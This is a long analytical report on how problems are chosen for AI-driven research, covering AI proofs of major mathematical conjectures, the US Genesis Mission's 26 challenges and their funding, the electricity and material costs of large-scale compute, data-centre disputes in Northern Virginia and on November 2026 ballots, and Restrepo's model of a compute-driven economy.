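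The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, seems to have needed less. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must set n switches to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. It was that every method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with n. OpenAI released a disproof on 26 October, with a Lean proof. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. This describes the search, and a person may still have chosen the problem. The more famous related question, P versus NP, remains open.

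### Value, fame or ease of checking

Social value explains little of this order. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result on the zeta function. The result removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. The Navier–Stokes equations matter to engineers, but a proof that a contrived flow can reach infinite speed won't change how they design wings.

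Fame had much more influence on what the companies tried. OpenAI started with the Millennium problems, and for its August release it picked problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The October collection included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. A problem's fame is a reasonable guide to whether mathematicians consider it deep, but famous problems also attract publicity.

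The order in which these problems were solved depended on how hard they were. The agents solved Euler before Navier–Stokes, and AI solved the version with an outside force before anyone announced a proof without one. OpenAI ranked problems by tractability when it moved its agents after the Euler result. It had started with several problems of great scale, then focused its effort where new evidence suggested that more work would be productive.

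Ease of checking also helped put mathematics on the list in the first place. The companies mostly describe these problems as a way to measure their models. OpenAI said it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on the progress of its AI, and it argues that testing models on mathematics will help it build tools for science. Scientific American similarly attributes the industry's interest to the objectivity of mathematics. A company that wants a score nobody can dispute will choose problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. A plan to cut child poverty could do far more good, but no computer program can certify that it works. Problems that are easy to check therefore get priority, though nobody openly adopted that rule.

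Within mathematics the rule matters less than it used to, since Lean can check a proof of almost any precise statement. Most of the 372 October results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, where one well-chosen object can settle the question. But being able to check a result doesn't show how important it is, so *About FrontierMath* describes a separate set of open problems that Epoch AI sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions.

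### Do pure results pay off later?

The usual defence of pure mathematics is that its uses are hard to foresee. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) gives several examples. Joseph Fourier broke functions into waves to solve an equation about heat, and the method spread to many other problems. Mathematicians developed group theory partly while looking for a formula to solve fifth-degree equations, and it became a general language for symmetry.

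This is a good reason to spend something on pure mathematics, but it only weakly supports starting with the most famous problems. If nobody can predict which results will prove useful, spreading the effort widely makes more sense. The October collection did this better than the September race, covering most broad areas of the subject at a low cost per result.

Aenugu also doubts that machine proofs will bring the same benefit. In Fourier's case and the others, the lasting benefit came from a new concept, which people needed because they can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. John Napier invented logarithms because he found long multiplications tedious. Mathematicians look for a new concept when they expect finding and using it to take less effort than continuing with the old ones. An AI that can follow a thousand-page argument has less need of a shortcut, so it may prove the theorem without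 producing a new concept.

The evidence on whether AI can invent new mathematical ideas is mixed. Aenugu cites a study in which GPT-2 failed to invent the idea of zero, but that model dates from 2019 and is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. The October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a tool for studying primes) and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the collection already build on it. Lei and Ren replaced an infinite series of corrections in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with a finite construction and removed three of the proof's stages. People can evidently draw simpler ideas out of a machine proof, but they have to do the simplifying themselves.

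### The work left for people

That work takes much longer than the search. Lei and Ren first explained OpenAI's 166-page manuscript in two papers, the second of which is *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). OpenAI's agents found the result in 88 hours, and Lei and Ren's simplified proof appeared 80 days after OpenAI announced it. The October collection alone contains hundreds of manuscripts. More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge reactions such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

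The companies have left much of this work to others. In August, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* but hoped that mathematicians would place them in context and develop the ideas. In October it promised to pay for workshops and conferences, and it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release results. Automatic formalisation should relieve referees of most line-by-line checking, but they will still have to judge whether a result is new, important and understandable. DeBardeleben uses the term "scarcity inversion" for this shift from a shortage of ideas to a shortage of the means to assess them.

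Speed also makes the reading harder. Alpöge and Buckmaster had planned to make their August proofs readable before publishing them, but they released them early once they learned of OpenAI's work. They hurried again in November because, as Buckmaster put it, "we couldn't risk waiting". Other researchers have to keep revising their papers. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) was submitted on 19 November, the day before Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their proof. A question from Ren also led to the discovery that the paper's theorem did not cover OpenAI's solution. The paper now has an added section that deals with both.

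Some results also remove the support for older conclusions. For years computer scientists argued that problems were hard by proving that no fast method exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those proofs are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. Someone now has to recheck the problems to find out which have faster solutions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect, since theorems that assumed it no longer depend on an unproved conjecture.

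Junior researchers may be harmed the most. A doctoral student usually needs a new problem that a beginner can solve in a few years, and AI can now solve many such problems from a single prompt. DeBardeleben adds that young scientists develop judgment by doing routine work delegated by their seniors, so institutions that give this work to agents will need another way to train them. Recent US payroll data show a widening employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The data cover many occupations and don't establish that AI caused the gap. If mathematics follows the same pattern, fewer people could soon have the training to understand a much larger number of proofs.

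## The Genesis Mission: how the US government chose 26 challenges for AI

The companies that applied AI to mathematics favoured famous problems whose answers a computer could check. A government may choose differently because it runs laboratories and answers to voters. The Genesis Mission is the US government's attempt to choose problems for AI on a national scale. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (Babin, 2025), from a House science committee hearing, the Department of Energy leads it in collaboration with the White House science office.

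The Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds a large part of American physics, and oversees 17 national laboratories with supercomputers, particle accelerators and test reactors. Genesis is meant to link those machines and their data to AI models through a shared platform, and so double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. In February 2026 the Department published 26 challenges to tackle using the platform.

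### What is on the list

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives each challenge one page. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Type | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and nuclear security | 8 | Weapons materials, weapons design and production, safety paperwork, test facilities, historic records, emergency response, smuggling and proliferation, tracing nuclear material |
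| Energy, water and clean-up | 7 | Nuclear power, fusion, the electricity grid, underground oil, gas and heat, water forecasts, buildings, radioactive waste |
| Discovery science | 6 | Quantum algorithms, quantum devices, new materials, autonomous laboratories, particle accelerators, unified physics |
| Industry and supply chains | 5 | Manufacturing, biotechnology, critical minerals, microelectronics, data centres |

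The nuclear power challenge has some of the firmest targets. The goal is for AI to help design, license, manufacture, build and run reactors, at least halving the schedule and cutting operating costs by more than 50%. One of the main tools is a digital twin, a computer model of a real machine that engineers update with the machine's data. Halving the schedule is ambitious. By Amdahl's law, if AI made the thinking ten times faster and changed nothing else, thinking would have to take up about 56% of the current schedule to halve the total. Pouring concrete and testing components take years, so AI would probably have to shorten those steps too.

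Another challenge addresses a bottleneck at the Department's nuclear test facilities, which can run only a limited number of experiments and have a backlog. An AI "facility operating system" would schedule the experiments, adjust them while they run and compare the readings with simulations, so that each test yields as much information as possible.

Other targets are looser. The challenge document sets a target of improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%, but the Department of Energy's accompanying press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), gives the figure as "up to 10 percent". Because 10% is a minimum in one document and a maximum in the other, it will be hard to judge whether Genesis met the target. For new materials, the challenge document's goal is to cut development from years or decades to between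 months and a few years, which the press release shortens to "from decades to months".

### Whose problems they are

According to the press release, the challenges were selected because each could bring measurable benefits to Americans and make good use of Genesis's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. The challenge document includes a "justification" for every entry, but these mostly explain why the Department is well placed to do the work. The document doesn't compare any problem with the alternatives.

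*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most of the challenges grew out of projects already under way at the national laboratories. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on digital twins at Idaho National Laboratory. Starting from existing work is a sensible way to get results quickly, because a laboratory with test reactors and decades of operating data can probably do more for nuclear power than for malaria. But a problem can suit the Department's strengths without being especially important.

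The gaps in the list mostly follow from that rule. No challenge is about a disease, farming, education or poverty, and medicine comes up mainly as a by-product of better accelerators and biotechnology. Climate change, wind power and solar power don't appear, although one challenge aims to get more oil and gas out of the ground. That omission reflects the government's politics rather than the Department's remit, since the Department has funded wind and solar research for decades. In late 2025 the administration renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, one of the laboratories working on the grid.

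The list changed when more agencies joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), from July, names 18 challenges and puts health first, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' health. Childhood cancer was included because the health department had joined since February, bringing its patient data and cancer centres, not because the disease had become more important.

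IFP thinks 26 challenges are too many. The executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which, as IFP points out, had one goal. IFP recommends a handful of priorities with outcomes that Congress can measure, but says the Department may find that difficult. Each laboratory works on different problems, so a shorter list would favour some laboratories, and members of Congress might oppose a programme that did nothing for their state. The first awards went to 278 projects, and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that 16 of the 17 laboratories are involved in them.

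Departmental boundaries also shaped Britain's list. The UK government published an AI for Science Strategy in the same month as Trump's order. Its priorities include fusion, materials, quantum technology and engineering biology, which all have close counterparts among the 26. But it also prioritizes medical research, and its first mission is to speed up drug discovery. It has nothing like the eight American challenges on nuclear weapons and security. The department that wrote it is responsible for civilian science, while the Ministry of Defence is responsible for Britain's weapons.

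The Sociotechnical Grand Challenges Coalition, a group of 23 people from research, industry, government and charities, has a very different list. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) set out its 12 areas in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*: identity, privacy, the provenance of content, payment for data, cooperation between AI agents, shared understanding between communities, democracy, the workplace, law, research, education and job transitions. They call the common task "reverse alignment", meaning that societies must redesign their institutions so that they can use AI safely and share its benefits. They argue mainly that this work is neglected, because preparing society for AI gets only a tiny fraction of the resources that go into making AI more capable.

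The two lists barely overlap. Even in research, Genesis aims to produce more results, whereas the Coalition worries that peer review can't cope with the papers AI already produces. The Coalition's list also reflects its makers' own work. One of its suggestions for funding research is quadratic funding, a method Weyl helped invent that gives extra weight to projects with many small backers. The list doesn't rank its 12 areas or set a budget, and some of the remedies carry serious risks. Weyl and colleagues praise India's digital identity system for bringing hundreds of millions of people into banking, but also report that its failures have denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest.

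### Weinberg's criteria

If every list reflects its makers, it would help to have a test that doesn't depend on who wrote the list. Alvin Weinberg proposed one in 1963, in an essay called *Criteria for Scientific Choice*. He was then the director of Oak Ridge, one of the laboratories that now take part in Genesis. Weinberg thought that specialists could answer two questions about their own field: is it ready to make progress, and are its scientists any good? These are the internal criteria. But specialists nearly always believe their field deserves more money, so Weinberg wanted outsiders to judge three further kinds of merit:

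- **Technological merit:** does the work serve a technology that people want?
- **Scientific merit:** how much does it illuminate neighbouring fields?
- **Social merit:** does it contribute to human welfare and to what a society values?

Two of the 26 challenges have very different results on this test. "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" would train an AI on particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys, in the hope that it finds anomalies and proposes new theories. "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy" would use AI to plan and run the electricity network, making decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

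| Criterion | Unifying physics | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for progress | Uncertain | Mostly |
| Competent scientists | Yes | Yes |
| Technological merit | Low or unknown | High |
| Scientific merit | High within physics, low elsewhere | Low |
| Social merit | Mostly the value of understanding | High |

Physics may not be ready for AI. The field has enormous amounts of data and excellent people, but if Amodei is right, it has plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. In that case, more thinking would help only if the existing data contain clues that physicists have missed. For the grid, the obstacle is the utilities, which hold the data and dislike taking risks with new technology.

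Weinberg himself rated high-energy physics poorly on the external criteria, because its discoveries had so little bearing on the rest of science. A physicist could reply that other fields still benefit from the tools. The Department of Energy similarly argues that the challenge will force AI to learn from very different kinds of data at once. That is plausible, but a problem that costs less to study might produce the same tools.

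The grid does better on two of the three external criteria, but this doesn't settle which challenge should come first, because Weinberg's scheme has no fixed weights for the different kinds of merit. Someone who cares most about understanding the universe could accept every rating in the table and still fund the physics. The criteria make that choice explicit, whereas the Department's document mixes jobs, security and scientific insight in a single paragraph on "national impact", so a reader can't tell how much weight each carried.

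### From ten thousand materials to two

Weinberg wrote when expert time was scarce. In an October 2026 paper from Los Alamos, another of the 17 laboratories, DeBardeleben asks what happens to these choices when expert time is plentiful. DeBardeleben argues that the shortage moves to selecting questions, making measurements, validating results and taking responsibility for decisions, and calls this shift the "scarcity inversion".

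In the paper's hypothetical materials search, simulations narrow ten thousand compositions to forty, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. That limit would be the same if the agents had proposed a hundred thousand compositions. Scientists must then connect even a good measurement to the instrument's calibration, the way the sample was made and the simulation's assumptions before they can declare a success.

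So the choice of which two matters a great deal. DeBardeleben wants anyone requesting instrument time to identify the uncertainty the work would reduce and explain how each possible result would change the plan. The programme should also reserve some time for tests that could prove its basic assumptions wrong. If the simulation has a flaw that makes brittle materials look strong, all forty survivors may be brittle, and ranking them more carefully won't reveal it.

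AI isn't yet good at choosing which ideas to test, which for now weakens the objection that it should make selection and validation easier too. The paper cites a test of how well AI ranks scientific hypotheses, in which even the better method was far from reliable. Better models may well fix that and get more information from each measurement, as the "facility operating system" is meant to do. But they still couldn't supply a missing measurement or the authority to accept a risk.

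The challenge on safety paperwork shows why authority matters. The Department says safety rules at its nuclear weapons facilities are too slow for its production goals, and it wants AI to draft safety analyses and cut planning and documentation time by more than half. An AI may well estimate the chance of an accident faster than a committee. But someone still has to decide whether that chance is acceptable to the people who work there and live nearby, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

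DeBardeleben's argument also gives a reason to rank some of the 26 challenges above others. A problem that needs only computing and public information gains nothing from a national laboratory's instruments. Finding new quantum algorithms is largely such a problem, and AI companies have already produced major results in theoretical computer science without a laboratory. But no outside company could assemble the archive of nuclear tests, which covers eight decades of work, much of it classified and some of it only on paper or in photographs. For different reasons, IFP takes a similar view, that the government should concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems of national coordination such as the grid.

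A Los Alamos scientist has an obvious interest in concluding that national laboratories will become more valuable, but that doesn't weaken the part of the argument that rests on physical measurement.

### The money after one year

Genesis began without dedicated new funding. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for teams to work on the challenges. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a project on the nuclear power challenge led by Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the programme had 297 projects by October.

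The headline sums are much larger. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry. Neither is all cash in hand. In July the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from 2027, though Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget. The companies are contributing computing power, access to AI models and similar help, which is useful but mostly adds to the supply of thinking. Instruments, technicians and reactor time still depend heavily on public money.

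Congress has been reluctant to fund Genesis. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology in the Department of Energy, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November allowed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the Department's existing offices. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the programme's impact.

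Other critics complain that Genesis takes money from existing research. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, understands that the $293 million came out of existing research budgets, and that the offices that lost it then had to compete to win it back. Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. IFP's account gives the critics some support. IFP found that most of the early money came from the Department's regular budget or from funds that laboratories can spend at their own discretion, and only part of it came from a new law. The opportunity cost is the value of the projects that went unfunded as a result. IFP's finding doesn't show how large that is, because some of the winning projects might have received money anyway.

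The administration's budget request for 2027 made the worry more serious. It would cut the Department's Office of Science by 13%, according to APS News (2026), or around $1.1 billion from a budget of about $8.2 billion. That is close to the sum requested for the new AI and quantum office, though the similarity doesn't prove that one would pay for the other. Physicists had been uneasy since the launch, when an anonymous observer told the journalist Adrian Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science". IFP likewise warns that some fields lack the data or instruments that AI needs and will still depend on ordinary support.

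The cuts also complicate the goal of doubling productivity. The same request would cut the National Science Foundation, which funds research at universities, by 54%. If the researchers it supports produced twice as much per dollar with the remaining 46%, their output would be 92% of what it is now. In its July announcement, the White House spoke of doubling research output, a much harder target to meet while budgets shrink.

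Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. On 8 December, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced a stopgap bill that would last until 19 March 2027. The bill included full-year budgets for Congress itself, military construction and veterans, but not for energy. Rosenberg's *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (2026) reported the same day that the Senate was still working on a much larger package and that it was unclear how to avoid a shutdown. Under the House plan, the Department would continue at roughly its 2026 funding level, and Congress might not decide which parts of Genesis to fund until spring.

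## Ten gigawatts: what computing power costs and who gets to use it

Companies have promised the Genesis Mission computing power that they could otherwise sell or use for their own research. Compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI, is scarce, so someone has to share it out. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AI might use ten gigawatts of compute to work out how to cure cancer, or to give every student on earth a personal tutor. (The industry measures compute by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) If compute is limited, he wrote, people will have to choose which to put first, but "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and warned that reaching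 that rate would take years.

### The electricity

Ten gigawatts running continuously for a year use 87.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), about as much as Finland. At Altman's target rate of a gigawatt a week, one company would add 52 gigawatts a year, raising its annual electricity use by 455 TWh each year. That is nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report summary from the International Energy Agency, puts their consumption that year at 485 TWh.

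In April, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its November outlook raises that to roughly 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). An earlier IEA projection of 945 TWh was slightly more than Japan's entire electricity consumption, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. At a gigawatt a week, new computing capacity would take about two years to add demand equal to Japan's. In less than 14 months, it would add as much demand as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to add between 2025 and 2030.

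Ten gigawatts would be only 0.3% of the world's electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh in 2025 according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. But the IEA expects world demand to grow by about 1,050 TWh a year up to 2027, and Altman's factory alone would add demand equal to 43% of that growth.

These figures assume that every server runs at full power all year. At 80% of full power, the yearly addition falls to 364 TWh. If servers last five years, a factory that makes a gigawatt of servers a week can never keep more than 260 gigawatts running, because after that all its output goes to replacing old machines. Even so, 260 gigawatts would use about 8% as much electricity as the whole world did in 2025.

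### Materials, equipment and money

Nvidia makes most of the chips for AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes on Nvidia's products. The table uses that figure, along with rough estimates for copper, land and water.

| Input | Ten gigawatts | A gigawatt a week, for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500–600 billion | $2.6–3.1 trillion |
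| Copper | 270,000 tonnes | 1.4 million tonnes |
| Land for the sites | 40 km² | 210 km² |
| Water for cooling on site | 33 billion litres a year | 170 billion litres a year |

The copper estimate comes from a Microsoft data centre in Chicago that needed about 27 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, building a gigawatt of capacity a week would take about 6% of the world's mined copper. The land estimate comes from OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and excludes land for the power supply. Solar farms that produced ten gigawatts on average would cover at least 800 km².

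The estimate of 33 billion litres of water is based on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's average for US data centres in 2023. That is about as much as 300,000 Americans use at home, a small amount nationally but a lot for a dry county. The laboratory also found that the power plants supplying data centres consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centres did on site.

Other bottlenecks are holding construction back more than these in 2026. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a June slide deck, lists six: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that feeds it data fast enough to keep it running, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

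The shortage of electrical equipment may take longer to fix. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a company can finish a data centre in two to three years, but power plants and lines usually take longer. Many American developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that, without the grid as backup, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws. This puts more pressure on the supply of gas turbines, orders for which rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which is equivalent to 15 to 27 weeks of output from Altman's proposed factory.

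Lists of planned projects are therefore a poor guide to what companies will build. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 gigawatts, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand.

Money could also become a bottleneck. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Altman's target would cost about four times that. The IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone, so the pace of building depends on whether investors keep expecting a good return.

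The fuel used to generate electricity determines much of a data centre's environmental impact. In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, Kitson (2026) reports from the IEA's November outlook that by 2030 gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply about 70%.

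### Why efficiency may not reduce demand

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If that rise and the tenfold efficiency gain applied to the same mix of tasks, the amount of work done would have grown at least fifteenfold.

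But people now also use AI to generate video, reason at length and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. They do so partly because AI has become cheap enough. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had made steam power cheaper, and that Britain burned more coal as a result. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect.

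Whether total energy use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Suppose the energy per task also fell by 80%. The model's total energy use would then fall by 60% if people did twice as much work with it, stay the same if they did five times as much, and double if they did ten times as much.

OpenAI is counting on strong demand. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes that when intelligence gets cheaper, "more work becomes worth doing", and that the revenue pays for more infrastructure. She also reports that one of the company's models helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The company plans to use the savings to expand.

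The IEA thinks known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. But it estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

### Who pays in Northern Virginia

The world's largest cluster of data centres is in Northern Virginia, mostly in Loudoun County, near Washington. In December 2024 JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, published a study of the industry's costs and benefits. It found that the region had 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, and that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia and added $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy.

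Most of those jobs come from construction. Building a typical data centre takes about 1,500 workers at the peak, while running one takes about 50. The lasting local benefit is tax revenue. In the county that gains most, data centres provide 31% of local revenue, which pays for schools and keeps taxes on homes down. Virginia gave up $928 million in the 2023 financial year by exempting the companies' equipment from sales tax.

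Residents objected to the hum of cooling equipment, diesel generators, new power lines, and windowless buildings close to houses. The fiercest dispute was over the Digital Gateway, a plan to build data centres on more than 2,000 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield. Prince William County approved it in December 2023 after a meeting that lasted about 27 hours. In August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given the public proper notice. Loudoun County had meanwhile ended the rule that let companies build data centres in some areas without a vote by elected officials.

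Electricity bills spread the cost much further. JLARC found that data centres were paying a fair share under 2024 rates, but that their growth would probably raise everyone's costs. By 2040 a typical household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation. If a utility builds new power plants and lines for data centres that never open, its other customers may have to cover the cost.

Virginia's utility regulator tried to reduce that risk in November 2025 by creating a separate class for the largest customers of Dominion, the main utility. Starting in 2027, customers that need at least 25 megawatts, such as large data centres, must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the wires and 60% of the generating capacity they reserve, even if they use less. In the same ruling, the regulator let Dominion raise a typical household's bill by about $11 a month in 2026 to cover various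 rising costs.

State rules don't cover every part of the bill. Virginia belongs to PJM, a regional grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor attributed $23.1 billion, nearly half the total cost of three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, to existing and expected data centres. That averages about $115 per resident per year over the three years the auctions cover, though businesses pay part of it. A family in Ohio helps pay for capacity that data centres in Virginia need, but gets none of Loudoun County's tax revenue.

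### The ballots of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that supported or would have helped the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a say over any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

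The result doesn't measure national opinion, because a question usually reaches a local ballot when somebody has organised a campaign about it. Twenty-one of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and four of those concerned separate pieces of land in one city. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. But developers looking for sites still have to deal with the places where opponents are organised.

Voters opposed data centres for more than the price of electricity. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

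The industry reasonably replies that a big, steady customer can lower the average price of electricity if the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the grid's large fixed costs. A 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that the US states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. The IEA reports that average US wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were also about the same as a year earlier, though wholesale prices leave out the cost of wires and the payments from PJM's auctions. It concludes that data centres need not raise prices, but that they can where supply is tight or where they arrive faster than new plants and lines, a description that now fits Northern Virginia.

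Companies have also begun to offer concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop seeking local property tax breaks. Such promises could settle much of the argument about bills if regulators enforce them. They would do little for a town that doesn't want the buildings on any terms, because that dispute is partly about values.

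### Does building remove the choice?

Altman is right that with twenty gigawatts, AI could work on cancer and tutoring at the same time. Even with ten, the only choice is which to do first, because people need to discover a cure only once and could then use the same machines for tutoring.

But the two causes may not be competing for compute. There are roughly 1.5 billion students in the world, so ten gigawatts would give each of them 58 kilowatt-hours a year. Altman has said that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate each student could have 470 replies a day, far more than a simple tutor would need to give. If every reply took a thousand times as much energy, as some demanding tasks do, each student would get about 170 a year, far too few for the most elaborate kind of tutor.

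Prices also suggest that a basic tutor is already affordable. After the July cut, OpenAI charged $0.20 for every million tokens its Luna model read and $1.20 for every million it wrote. A tutor that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million for each student every year would cost $6.40 per student annually, or just under $10 billion for all 1.5 billion students. But many students couldn't use it. UNESCO reported in 2023 that only 40% of the world's primary schools had an internet connection. Laboratory work and clinical trials would still limit progress on cancer, however much compute there was.

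Ten gigawatts of data centres would cost $500–600 billion, as much as the US National Cancer Institute would spend in 70 to 80 years at its present budget. The comparison is a little unfair, since investors expect data centres to earn money and would not otherwise give it all to cancer research. But building them also takes engineers, transformers and grid connections that could be used elsewhere. A turbine that powers a data centre, for example, can't replace an old coal plant.

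Good causes face their hardest competition for computing power from everything else people want AI to do. Demand for video, software and entertainment has no obvious limit, and those customers pay. If new capacity goes to whoever pays most, a cause without money may have no better access to computing power after that capacity is built than before. Cheaper compute helps such causes because the same donation buys more, but someone still has to pay for it.

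### Prices in an economy that runs on compute

A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo describes what happens when compute becomes the main scarce input. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work, if it has enough compute. (Restrepo, who teaches at Yale, sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) People and machines can both supply each type of work:

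work done = hours of human work + compute used / α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to match one hour of human work. It might be low for bookkeeping and very high for nursing.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include live performance or crafts. As compute grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, because any bottleneck left to a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. If all work is of this kind, output eventually becomes:

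output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all human workers)

The price of a unit of compute equals the output that one more unit produces, and wages depend on that price. If an extra unit produces $2 of output and it takes 40 units to do an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse earns $80 an hour. A bookkeeper whose hour of work takes five units earns $10. Neither wage rises as the economy grows, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Total wages are still higher than before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

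That proviso matters a good deal, and so does Restrepo's assumption that computers will control machines that do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some essential physical work can never be automated. In its main case, physical work keeps a constant share of income. If that share is 30% and the number of workers doesn't change, ten times as much compute raises output only fivefold. The turbine and transformer shortages of 2026 suggest that this version is closer to the present economy.

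Restrepo also works out how much compute an efficient economy would give to science in the long run:

share for science = g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

In this formula, g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Restrepo doesn't assign values to these, but suppose compute grows by 30% a year, ρ is 2% and γ is 1. Science then gets 48% of compute if β is 1, and 24% if β is 3. Impatience makes little difference, since raising ρ to 5% lowers the 24% share only to 22%. While technology is still behind what the available research capacity could support, science should get more than its long-run share.

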